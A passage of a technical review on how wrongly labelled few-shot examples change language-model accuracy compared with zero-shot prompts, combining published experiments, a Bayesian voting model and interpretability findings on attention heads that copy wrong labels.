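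Calibration divides each label's probability by an estimate of the model's built-in preference for that label. In those tests it also reduced sensitivity and generally raised accuracy, but Kossen and colleagues found that it rarely helped, perhaps because their prompts were much longer.

Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity to wrong labels rose as they increased the number of examples from 1 to 16. Min and colleagues saw little change between small and larger prompts, but they used 16 examples in most experiments. Kossen and colleagues used many more examples and found that random labels did more harm as the prompt grew. Adding examples can therefore increase both the gain from correct labels and the loss from wrong ones, so a longer prompt isn't automatically safer when some of the available examples are mislabelled.

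Model size matters too. Kossen and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to random labels, and only one of the models that Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters.

### Task recognition and task learning

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing two ways a model can benefit from examples. In task recognition, the examples only show the model which familiar task it faces, and the model does that task as it learned to in training. For instance, a few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify sentiment classification. In task learning, the model works out a new mapping from input to label using the examples.

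They define task recognition precisely. The prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

P(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = P(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

If this held exactly, shuffling the labels among the examples would change nothing.

To separate task recognition from learning the mapping between inputs and labels, Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. The first kind had correct labels, so the model could use both abilities. The second had random labels, which were meant to leave only task recognition. The third gave no description of the task and consistently replaced each class's label with an arbitrary symbol, such as a number. The model couldn't recognise the task from these symbols, so it had to learn the mapping.

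Accuracy with random labels was roughly the same for small and large models, and it didn't improve with more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. When symbols replaced the labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with symbols as with the correct labels. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels was negligible for small models with few examples, but it grew with model size and the number of examples.

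Wrong labels do no harm if the examples only help a model identify the task and the label names are valid, but they give the model a worse mapping if it learns how inputs map to labels from the examples. This distinction fits the disagreement quite well. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested were small, so they probably relied more on task recognition.

How fast accuracy falls also depends on the task. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the researchers, which no model could have seen, and asked models who wrote each one. The LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and improved with more examples. A model can't do this task from a zero-shot prompt, so correctly labelled examples help a lot, but the whole gain depends on the labels being right. The banking task falls somewhere in between, since the intent names explain only part of the mapping.

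The weak point in this account is its assumption that random labels prevent task learning and have no other effect. If a model only recognised the task, examples with random labels would help it or, at worst, make no difference. But GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 75.5% with no examples to 53.6% with random labels, so something in the examples must have harmed it, such as false pairings or an uneven mix of labels that arose by chance. Accuracy with random labels therefore seems to measure task recognition minus some harm from the examples.

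Smaller models also show task learning. Yoo and colleagues replaced the label names with letters or numbers, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX did better when these were correctly paired with the examples than when the real names were assigned at random.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. An ensemble of two small models that combined the abilities outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

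### Curves for newer models

There seems to be no full curve of accuracy against the share of wrong labels, from 0 to 100%, for a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The recent evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly covers the two ends of that range.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to giving a curve of accuracy against the number of wrong labels. Liu tested six base models, meaning models not trained to follow instructions, on toy tasks such as deciding whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. Each prompt had eight examples, and Liu increased the number labelled "cat" and measured accuracy on descriptions of dogs. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven of the eight examples labelled "cat", and 0% with all eight.

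This measures how one-sided the labels are rather than the share that are wrong, but it shows how quickly accuracy can collapse once no example has the right label. A single correct "dog" example fully restored accuracy if it came last in the prompt, but had no effect if it came first. This is an extreme version of the order effect that Kossen and colleagues found.

Liu also ran a four-class version with random labels, about three-quarters of which would be wrong.

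| Model | Zero-shot | Balanced labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 78% | 73% |

Neither model gained from the examples even with balanced labels, so the few-shot prompt was already behind the zero-shot prompt before label noise lowered accuracy by 32 points for Pythia and 5 for Llama. These are very small models on a very easy task, and the scores cover only one class of test item. But the pattern is plausible for any task that a model can already do from the zero-shot prompt.

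*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports results on more realistic tasks. Flipping all eight example labels cut the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.3% to 52.8%, compared with 69.5% for zero-shot. If accuracy fell linearly with the share of wrong labels, the few-shot prompt would drop below zero-shot at 37% wrong, or about three labels out of eight. The real curve could bend either way, as the results for GPT-J and LLaMA-2-70B show.

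*Learn to Select* (2025) reversed the example labels in prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and concluded that label correctness can matter substantially. With most of the example-selection methods it tested, accuracy fell less when the model had to separate subjective from objective sentences than it did on two sentiment tasks. Its explanation is that the subjective-objective distinction is subtler, while calling a positive review "negative" directly contradicts what the words mean.

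Without a measured slope, it's hard to know what share of wrong labels would cancel the gain from few-shot examples in a current model. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, the OpenAI models gained about 3 points from 20 clean examples. With GPT-J's average slope of 0.31, 10% wrong labels would be enough to cancel a gain of that size. With a slope of 0.1, it would take 30%. Most of the audited datasets listed earlier have error rates between 1% and 17%, so on many of them, which prompt is better could depend on the slope.

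## What does theory predict when some labels are wrong?

A simple theory explains much of the difference between the measured curves. It treats the model as a learner that starts with a belief about the answer and revises it with each example. It predicts a break-even point, the number of examples at which a few-shot prompt with wrong labels starts to outperform a zero-shot prompt.

### The zero-shot answer as a starting belief

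Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, described in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which a learner combines a prior belief with the probability of the evidence. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so. They argue that most training documents keep to one subject and format, so a network that predicts the next word well must work out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden kind the "concept". One concept is the short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has inferred this concept continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

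The prediction is an average over all the concepts θ that the model knows:

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(y | θ, prompt) × P(θ | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, P(θ | prompt) is proportional to the prior probability of θ times the probability of the examples under θ. After n examples, a rival concept θ has this weight relative to the true concept θ*:

relative weight = [P(θ) / P(θ*)] × exp(n × r)

Here r is the average of ln(P(example | θ) / P(example | θ*)) over the examples. When the examples fit the true concept better, r is negative and the weight on rival concepts shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions then become optimal as n grows. The main condition is that each example provides more information about the concept than the prompt loses by joining unrelated examples, which rarely appear together in ordinary text.

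That loss can matter even when every label is correct. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language and found a setting where few-shot accuracy began below zero-shot accuracy and recovered as they added examples. The clean gain was therefore negative for short prompts. They suspect that the odd structure of the prompt distracted the networks.

The proof assumes that every example comes from the true concept, so it doesn't cover wrong labels. It also assumes that the true concept gives every token a nonzero probability. Otherwise, a single label with zero probability under the true concept would reduce that concept's weight to zero, and no number of correct examples could restore it.

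Label noise requires one more quantity, the share ε of labels that the learner expects to be wrong. Take a task with two classes, A and B, and call an example relevant if its true class is the same as the query's. If a relevant examples have the label A and b have the label B, then

log-odds of A = L₀ + (a − b) × ln((1 − ε) / ε)

L₀ is the zero-shot log-odds of A over B, ln(P(A) / P(B)). Each A label adds a fixed weight to the log-odds and each B label subtracts it. The weight is larger when the learner expects fewer labelling errors. Suppose the right answer is A, the zero-shot probability of A is 90% (so L₀ = 2.2), and the prompt contains one relevant example wrongly labelled B.

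| Share of wrong labels the learner expects | Weight of one label | Belief in A after one wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 8% |
| 5% | 2.9 | 32% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 50% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 69% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 79% |

One wrong label cuts a learner's confidence in A from 90% to 8% if the learner expects almost no label errors. A learner that expects a fifth of the labels to be wrong becomes less confident but still answers A. A label that contradicts the zero-shot answer overturns it if the learner thinks the label is less likely to be wrong than the answer. For a language model, the expected error rate ε depends on the training text, where lists of labelled items are presumably right most of the time, so a low value is plausible.

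### Counting votes

A learner with a low ε ends up following the majority. In the example above, any value below 10% means that a lead of one vote among the relevant examples decides the answer, whatever the zero-shot belief was. The error rate of such a learner is the chance that most of its n relevant examples have wrong labels. If labels are wrong independently at rate r, that chance is

error = Σ C(n, j) × rʲ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2

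If the model follows the majority label among the relevant examples, its error rate with three such examples and 20% noise is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. If the zero-shot prompt errs on 10% of queries, the few-shot prompt does clearly worse with one relevant example, slightly worse with three, and better with five.

| Relevant examples | Error at 20% noise | Noise rate that ties with a 10% zero-shot error | Noise rate that ties with a 2% zero-shot error |
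|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 24.7% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 27.9% | 17.3% |

With correct labels this voter makes no errors, so the clean gain is the full 10 points of zero-shot error. The noise loss is 20, 10.4 or 5.8 points, depending on n. If a model already gets 98% right from the instruction, three relevant examples help only if the noise rate is below about 8%, which is lower than the rate in several of the audited datasets.

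The prediction depends on n, not on the total number of examples, k. Mauck and Mueller's banking prompt had 50 examples, but n was 1 for most queries. On film reviews, n can be much larger, because the uncertainty is about whether the words "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings, and a correctly labelled negative review helps to resolve that for a positive query too.

Having more classes helps if the wrong labels are spread across them. With five classes and three relevant examples, two wrong labels usually differ from each other, which produces a three-way tie instead of a wrong majority. If the learner breaks ties at random, its error at 20% noise is 8.0%, below the 10% zero-shot error. Real mistakes between similar classes are much less spread out.

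### Relying partly on the prior

A learner that simply follows the majority label makes no use of its zero-shot belief. A learner that knows 20% of the labels are wrong gives each label a weight of 1.4, so a lead of one vote can't outweigh a zero-shot belief of 2.2, but a lead of three can. If the zero-shot errors are independent of the label errors, the error rates are as follows.

| Relevant examples | Follows the majority | Expects 20% of labels to be wrong |
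|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 3.2% |

The second learner never does worse than its zero-shot answer. More generally, extra evidence can't raise the expected error of a learner whose prior and noise rate are both correct, because the learner can always give weak evidence a small weight. So when noisy examples push a model below its zero-shot accuracy, the theory implies that the cause is either a wrong estimate, such as too low an ε or too little confidence in the zero-shot answer, or the distracting prompt structure.

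Real models fall somewhere between relying only on the examples and ignoring them. When Yoo and colleagues made all 16 example labels wrong on SST-2, GPT-J scored 49.4%. A learner that relied only on the examples would have scored about 10%, because its predictions would be the reverse of those it made with correct labels. A learner that ignored the examples would have stayed near the zero-shot score of 75.5%.

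### Votes that are unequal or not independent

Voting reduces errors by averaging them, and this works best when the votes count equally. Suppose that one of five relevant examples gets 40% of the weight and the other four get 15% each. The label of the heavily weighted example then wins whenever at least one of the others agrees with it. At 20% noise, the error is 11.9%, compared with 5.8% under equal weights, so the few-shot prompt does worse than a zero-shot prompt with a 10% error. In the extreme case, the model copies the label of one neighbour, and its error equals the noise rate. This can happen when a system retrieves the most similar examples.

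There is good evidence that the examples have unequal weights. In an equal vote, four wrong labels out of 16 could never outvote the other 12, yet four wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy on SST-2 by 14 points. LLaMA-2-70B, which kept most of its accuracy with about 30% of the labels wrong, behaved more like an equal vote. Accuracy also depends on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples in their artificial language, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same examples, whereas an equal vote would give the same result in any order.

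Systematic noise is worse because the wrong labels are the same across examples. For instance, annotators might follow a mistaken convention for one kind of text, so that on 10% of queries every relevant example has the same wrong label. If the remaining errors are random and the overall noise rate is still 20%, five relevant examples give an error of 11.0%, almost double the figure for independent errors, and more examples can never bring it below 10%. If all the noise were systematic, the error would stay at 20% for any number of examples.

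Extra examples can increase errors when most of the relevant labels are wrong. If 60% of the labels are wrong for some kind of text, one relevant example misleads the voter 60% of the time and five mislead it 68% of the time. A dataset with 10% noise overall can easily contain such groups of text, as the memos filed as letters in RVL-CDIP suggest. A test that flips labels at random at the same average rate would miss this effect.

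### How Bayesian are language models?

The theory describes an ideal learner, and language models measurably depart from that ideal. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian learner's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing the next item, weighted by how likely it thinks each possible item is. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistical models, cites evidence that language models violate this property, which implies that their in-context learning is not strictly Bayesian. Prompts whose labels all name one class also pose a problem for the theory.

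The arithmetic above is still a useful baseline because it shows how much a given noise rate must harm an ideal voter. Any further harm must come from how the model weighs its examples.

### Transformers trained on mislabelled prompts

Several groups have trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial classification tasks, where they can choose the noise rate and compare the network with standard statistical methods.

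Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, used prompts of 64 examples, each a list of seven numbers labelled with one of three classes. They flipped each label to a random wrong class with 30% probability, in both training and testing. The model's accuracy was comparable to that of logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard classifiers fitted to the same examples.

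They also worked out how the network does it. Let X hold the numbers for each example and Y its label. Each layer then does approximately this:

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

X becomes X + α′AX, and Y becomes Y + γ′AY

The matrix A sets how strongly each example influences each item, and its entries are larger for pairs with similar numbers or matching labels. Each layer moves items towards a weighted average of the examples they resemble. The query starts without a label, so at first examples influence it only according to how similar their numbers are to its own. It gains a label as it passes through the layers. Without label noise, these equations closely reproduced the original network's outputs (R² of about 0.9), and the same pattern of weights appeared when Lutz and colleagues trained with noise.

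Lutz and colleagues explain the robustness with the voting argument. Correct labels reinforce each other, while random flips spread over the other classes and mostly cancel. With 30% noise and three classes, about 70% of the labels in a class are right and 15% go to each wrong class, which is a wide margin when each class has about 21 examples. They also proved that, if the classes are far enough apart, a query's initial lean towards the right class grows exponentially from layer to layer. A lean towards the wrong class would presumably grow as well, so the averaging has to produce a lean towards the right class early on.

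Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, looked for benign overfitting, in which a model reproduces the wrong labels of its examples but still classifies new items correctly. Their noise tests used a single learned matrix W instead of a full transformer. The items come from two clusters centred on μ and −μ, with labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, and the model computes

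μ̂ = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, then score = μ̂ᵀWx

Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term in the sum. At flip rate r, the average therefore tends towards (1 − 2r)μ, which is 0.6μ at 20% and 0.2μ at 40%. The signal shrinks but keeps its direction, and the class depends only on the sign of the score. With 20 examples, 20% of them mislabelled, accuracy on correctly labelled queries still reached 100%.

At a 40% flip rate, they say the model still generalised well, though its accuracy on the training tasks never reached 100%. With 20 labels, more than half are wrong in 13% of prompts and exactly half in another 12%. Any learner would follow the wrong majority in the first case and guess in the second, so accuracy at this flip rate can't exceed about 81%. At a 20% flip rate, the limit is 99.8%.

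Chandrupatla and colleagues also flipped query labels, so the best possible score at 20% noise is 80%. The model reached 80% when the clusters were far apart but did no better than guessing when they were close. Label noise is therefore much easier to average out when the classes are distinct.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, also found that transformers trained on simple functions showed "notable resilience" to several kinds of noise in the example labels. Adding noise to the training data made them more robust. The theory predicts this, because a network trained on noisy prompts can learn a realistic ε.

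These results support the voting argument but are weak evidence on whether few-shot prompts beat zero-shot ones. In the tasks built by Lutz and colleagues and by Chandrupatla and colleagues, every prompt has new, randomly drawn classes, so a network without examples can only guess. Examples can therefore help a great deal, and there is no good prior for them to overturn. A language model classifying film reviews probably has a good prior already, so examples can add little and may overturn it.

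### What a task description is worth in examples

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) study how good a task description has to be before examples add little to it. They measure a description's value by the number of extra examples that would lower the error as much. They treat the description as a prior with two properties: specificity is how little uncertainty it leaves if it is about the right task, and reliability is the probability that it is about the right task.

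The main setting is regression, where the answer is a number. Each task has five unknown weights, and each example gives five inputs and an output with some random noise. The description supplies a guess at the weights. Without a description or examples, the best predictor has an average squared error of 50. A reliable description, which places each weight within about 0.1, cuts the error to 0.05. Without a description, it takes 106 examples to reach 0.05, since the error after t examples is roughly 5/(t − 6).

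Now suppose the same description is about the wrong task one time in ten. The best predictor can't tell from a zero-shot prompt whether the description is right, so it shrinks its guess by a tenth and has an error of about 9.5. Fewer than five examples would do as well. Making the description a hundred times more specific raises its value from 5.9 examples to 106 if it is reliable, but only from 4.1 to 4.7 if it is wrong one time in ten.

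| Description | Value with no examples | Value after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and specific | 106 | 103 |
| Specific, but wrong one time in ten | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Reliable but vague | 4.7 | 0.45 |

Most of the lost value returns once there are enough examples to tell whether the description fits. The unreliable description is worth 4.6 examples after three examples have been seen, and 18.5 after eight.

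For classification prompts, this suggests that when class definitions are clear and trustworthy, correctly labelled examples add little, so a modest loss from wrong labels is enough to cancel the gain. When class names are misleading, as with some of the overlapping intents in BANKING77, the instruction is less reliable and a few good examples help more.

Nguyen and colleagues also show what happens when a learner's expectations are wrong. They trained small transformers on prompts that always described the right task, then tested them on prompts that described the wrong task one time in ten. With six or more examples, these networks did worse with the description than without it. Networks trained on prompts with irrelevant descriptions 1% of the time did not have this problem. A learner with too low an ε makes the same mistake with labels instead of descriptions.

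Language models can also err by relying too heavily on examples. In a simpler test, the prompt gave a description as informative as 36 examples, followed by a few numbers to learn from. After four numbers, the ideal weight on the description was 0.90, but six open-weight models answering without reasoning gave it only 0.18 to 0.44. With reasoning enabled, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B came close to the ideal predictor. If models treat labels the same way, wrong ones will do more harm when a model answers without reasoning. Changing the wording of the description also changed the weights substantially. When the prompt said that the mean was "about" a value, "give or take" some amount, Gemma 4 31B's weight on the description rose from 0.18 to 1.45.

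### From regression to classification

The figure of 106 doesn't apply to classification because it depends on the number of unknown weights and on squared error, which keeps falling as the estimate becomes more precise. Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches class, so extra precision soon stops improving it.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a classification test, in which the task was to sort messages into two folders by a hidden rule. The rule names two properties, such as requesting a payment or concerning travel, and says whether each must be present or absent for a message to go into folder A. There are 60 possible rules. A broad note in the prompt narrows them to 20, and a specific note narrows them to two. The table shows how much each note helps an ideal predictor, measured in correctly sorted messages.

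| Note | No sorted messages | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Specific | 3.7 | 11.4 | 14.8 |
| Specific, but wrong half the time | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The numbers are much smaller than in regression, but reliability still matters a great deal. The specific note gains value as sorted messages are added, whereas the reliable, specific description in the regression test lost a little value as examples were added. With two sorted messages in the prompt and the models reasoning, the specific note was worth 9.9 messages to Claude Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol, compared with the ideal 11.4.

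The limit on unreliable descriptions also applies beyond the regression model. Nguyen and colleagues show that, under squared error, a description that is wrong with probability 1 − p leaves at least a fraction 1 − p of the original error, however specific it is. An instruction that is wrong one time in ten therefore leaves at least a tenth of the error until the prompt includes examples.

None of these experiments includes wrong labels. The outputs in the regression tasks are noisy, but the noise is small and random and the ideal predictor uses the correct noise level, so it averages out. A misfiled message in the sorting test would do more damage, because the ideal predictor discards every rule that conflicts with a sorted message and would permanently eliminate the true one. A predictor that allowed for errors would keep the true rule but learn more slowly. By a rough count of information,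 a two-way label that is wrong 20% of the time carries 0.28 bits instead of 1, so about 3.6 such labels replace one correct label. The specific note, worth 3.7 correctly sorted messages at the start, would then be worth about 13 messages if a fifth of them were misfiled.

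## What happens inside a model that reads a wrong label?

A wrong label can change a prediction only if some part of the network carries it from the example to the query. In the small, public-weight models that researchers have examined, attention heads in the later layers copy the labels of earlier examples that resemble the query, whether those labels are right or wrong.

### Attention heads, induction heads and the logit lens

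A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and a series of layers each add their output to that list. Researchers call this running total the token's residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and all earlier ones, then adds the weighted average of their information to the token's residual stream. Other components, called MLPs, process each token on its own. The model makes its prediction from the residual stream of the last token.

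An induction head continues a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B C A B, it copies C, the token that followed the earlier B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a previous-token head in an earlier layer first writes information about B into the position of C, and the induction head then uses that information to find C. In a few-shot prompt, a looser version of this operation copies the label that followed an earlier text of the same kind.

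The logit lens reads a prediction from a middle layer. A model normally turns the last layer's residual stream h into a score for every possible next token, by normalising h and multiplying it by a matrix W. The logit lens does the same with the residual stream after an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W × norm(h at layer ℓ)

This shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there, with no extra training.

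### How a label reaches the answer

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced label copying in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts listed short sentences with meaningless labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, so the models had to infer the mapping from the examples.

About 20 attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it, so that token holds both the label and the sentence's class. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the query. About 90 heads in the upper layers then attend to the labels whose stored class matches the query's, and copy them.

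Mislabelled examples go through the same steps. Gao and Gao replaced one of six example sentences with a sentence of the other class but kept the original label, which was then wrong. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. Across the three models and two kinds of meaningless label, the margin fell by 0.9 to 2.1, which cuts the odds of the right label by a factor of 2.4 to 8. Swapping in a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. In Qwen3-4B, about 60% of the effect of the wrong label passed through 20 of the copying heads.

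The copying heads behave somewhat like the voters in the theory above. A head's total weight on the matching labels stays nearly constant as the number of those labels grows. In one Qwen3-4B head, the total was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine. Because the labels share this weight, each wrong label has less influence when more right ones accompany it.

Copying also depends on repetition. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice, and this signal helps switch copying on. The effect is much weaker in Llama-3.2-3B. Mauck and Mueller's banking prompt had one example per intent, but it also listed the intent names, and it isn't clear whether a name in a list counts as a repeat.

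When the labels are real words, their meaning also affects the answer. Gao and Gao ran prompts with ordinary labels such as "animal" and "food", then swapped the two words throughout. Comparing the two versions showed that the examples contribute 2.7 to 2.9 to the margin and the meaning of the words contributes 2.2 to 2.7. These contributions add up to about 5 when the labels are correct and nearly cancel when every label is wrong, which leaves the model close to undecided. That fits the 49.4% that GPT-J scored on SST-2 with all its labels wrong. The contribution from word meaning doesn't run through the copying heads, so wrong labels offset it without removing it.

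### Accuracy layer by layer

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how accuracy changes across a model's layers. They used 14 text classification datasets and 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them tuned to follow instructions. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples (20 for GPT2-XL), in both correct-label and permuted-label versions.

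The experiments measured calibrated accuracy. With two classes, this counts an answer as right if the model gives the correct label a higher probability than that label's median probability over the dataset. This offsets a model's general preference for one label word.

With 40 examples, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, random labels by 15, and permuted labels on half the examples by 12. The errors were systematic. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the label given by the permuted rule about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

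Measured with the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers is similar whether the examples are labelled correctly or not. From what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer onward, accuracy keeps rising with correct labels but falls with wrong ones, a decline they call "overthinking". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split occurs between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. When they made 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels wrong, the accuracy curves varied smoothly between the all-correct and all-wrong curves.

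To find out which components were responsible, they removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16.

| GPT-J, average of 14 datasets | Permuted labels | Correct labels | Noise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 points |
| Late MLPs removed | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 points |
| Late attention heads removed | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 points |
| Late layers removed entirely | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 points |

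Removing the late layers gains about 10 points with wrong labels and loses 1.5 points with correct ones. Nearly all of the gain comes from removing the attention heads. However, 16 points of the loss caused by wrong labels remain, so those labels have already done considerable harm by layer 16. These results don't establish that the model has the right answer in its middle layers and then discards it.

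GPT-J also gives the most favourable result of the three models with reported averages. The same operation raised accuracy under permuted labels from 42.0% to 44.6% in GPT2-XL and from 45.2% to 46.1% in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. On all 14 datasets, Llama2-7B did better when stopped at layer 19. Prompt format also matters. Under wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell for ten of the 15 formats for SST-2.

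The right answers in the middle layers seem to come from the meaning of the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2, stopping the model early no longer gave better-than-chance accuracy on prompts with wrong labels.

### The comparison with no examples

The accuracy lost to label noise isn't enough to tell whether the few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot one. Halawi and colleagues plot a zero-shot curve but give no figures for it. The nearest substitute is GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy of 41.6% on the 16 datasets from Yoo and colleagues, several of which Halawi and colleagues also use. That is above the 37.4% the full model reaches with permuted labels and below the 47.7% it reaches without its late layers.

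On those numbers, the late layers would account for the whole shortfall against zero-shot. The comparison is rough, though, because Yoo and colleagues used different prompts and uncalibrated accuracy. Calibration generally raised scores in their tests, so a calibrated zero-shot score could well exceed 47.7%, and the few-shot prompt would then still score lower after the repair.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

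Halawi and colleagues then searched for the individual heads responsible, which they call false induction heads. Such a head should give weight to the labels of earlier examples, prefer those whose texts belong to the query's class, and raise the probability of the labels it copies. They scored the first two properties together. With m classes:

score = (weight on labels of same-class examples) − (weight on labels of other examples) / (m − 1)

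The head scores come from a toy task of sorting words such as "onions" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. Setting the output of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9% on average over the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

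The five heads also had the third property. On the toy task, their average direct effect was to raise the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

The result is more convincing because the heads were found on a toy task and still mattered on film reviews and news. It is weaker for prompts that resemble real data. Removing the heads reduced the gap by an average of 15% when only half the labels were permuted, and 31% when the labels were random. These are averages of percentages, which become erratic on datasets where the gap is small. For example, the reported reduction on MRPC with random labels is 116%. Most audited datasets also have far fewer wrong labels than any of these prompts.

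### One wrong example among several right ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested prompts with much less mislabelling, only one wrong example among four to eight. They used two tasks that a model can't do without examples. In one, the examples are arithmetic problems with a hidden operator. Three of them, 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, show that the operator is addition, but the fourth, 7 ? 2 = 5, uses subtraction. The model is then asked for 6 ? 3. The other task teaches invented words, such as "zandolex" for purple, and one example gives the wrong colour.

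The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 on the operator task. Accuracy still fell when the prompt had eight examples, seven of them right. The prompts asked the models to think step by step, and the Qwen models ran in their reasoning mode, so reasoning didn't remove the problem in models of this size.

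On the operator task, when the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. These errors would never occur if each example had an equal vote, because the wrong rule always has one vote against at least three. A learner that assumed every label was correct would fail differently, because no rule would fit all the examples.

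Zero-shot prompts could not realistically have outperformed few-shot prompts with wrong labels on these tasks. With no examples, the models scored between 32% and 42% on the operator task, about what guessing among three operators gives, and between 3% and 8% on the invented words. Correct examples added between 27 and 97 points, depending on the model, the task and the number of examples. Wrong labels reduced scores by 16 points on average, which leaves most of that gain. Only a loss near the 58-point maximum could bring a model back to its zero-shot level. On a task where correct examples add only 3 or 4 points, a 16-point loss would put few-shot prompts below zero-shot, but there the model could also rely on what it learned in training, so the loss might be smaller.

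Jiao and colleagues also looked for where in the model the wrong example takes effect. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a layer's numbers contain a given piece of information. With one wrong example, the probes detected both the right and the wrong operator in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed a clear preference between them only in the late layers. In one set of results with four examples, the right operator had a probability of 0.39 at the last layer shown and the wrong one 0.22. With no wrong example, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.

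They link the two stages to two types of head:

- Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, give a lot of weight to examples at particular positions, and their output changes sharply when such an example is wrong. The score multiplies the head's average weight on the example by the relative change in its output.
- Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, favour the right rule when all the examples are right, and favour it less, or favour the wrong one, when a single example changes. The score is the size of that shift.

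Removing a few heads of either type improved accuracy slightly. The largest relative gain was 11%, from removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B. For Qwen3-4B, the gain never exceeded 2%. Removing random heads slightly reduced accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, half of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same on both tasks, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads. The late susceptible heads therefore look more like general copying heads, while the early vulnerability heads depend more on the task.

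### Where the wrong example sits

Jiao and colleagues found that the same wrong example did more harm at some positions in the prompt than at others, although every example carried equal evidence. Removing vulnerability heads reduced the variance between positions by 12 to 22%, so these heads explain some of the position effect but not most of it.

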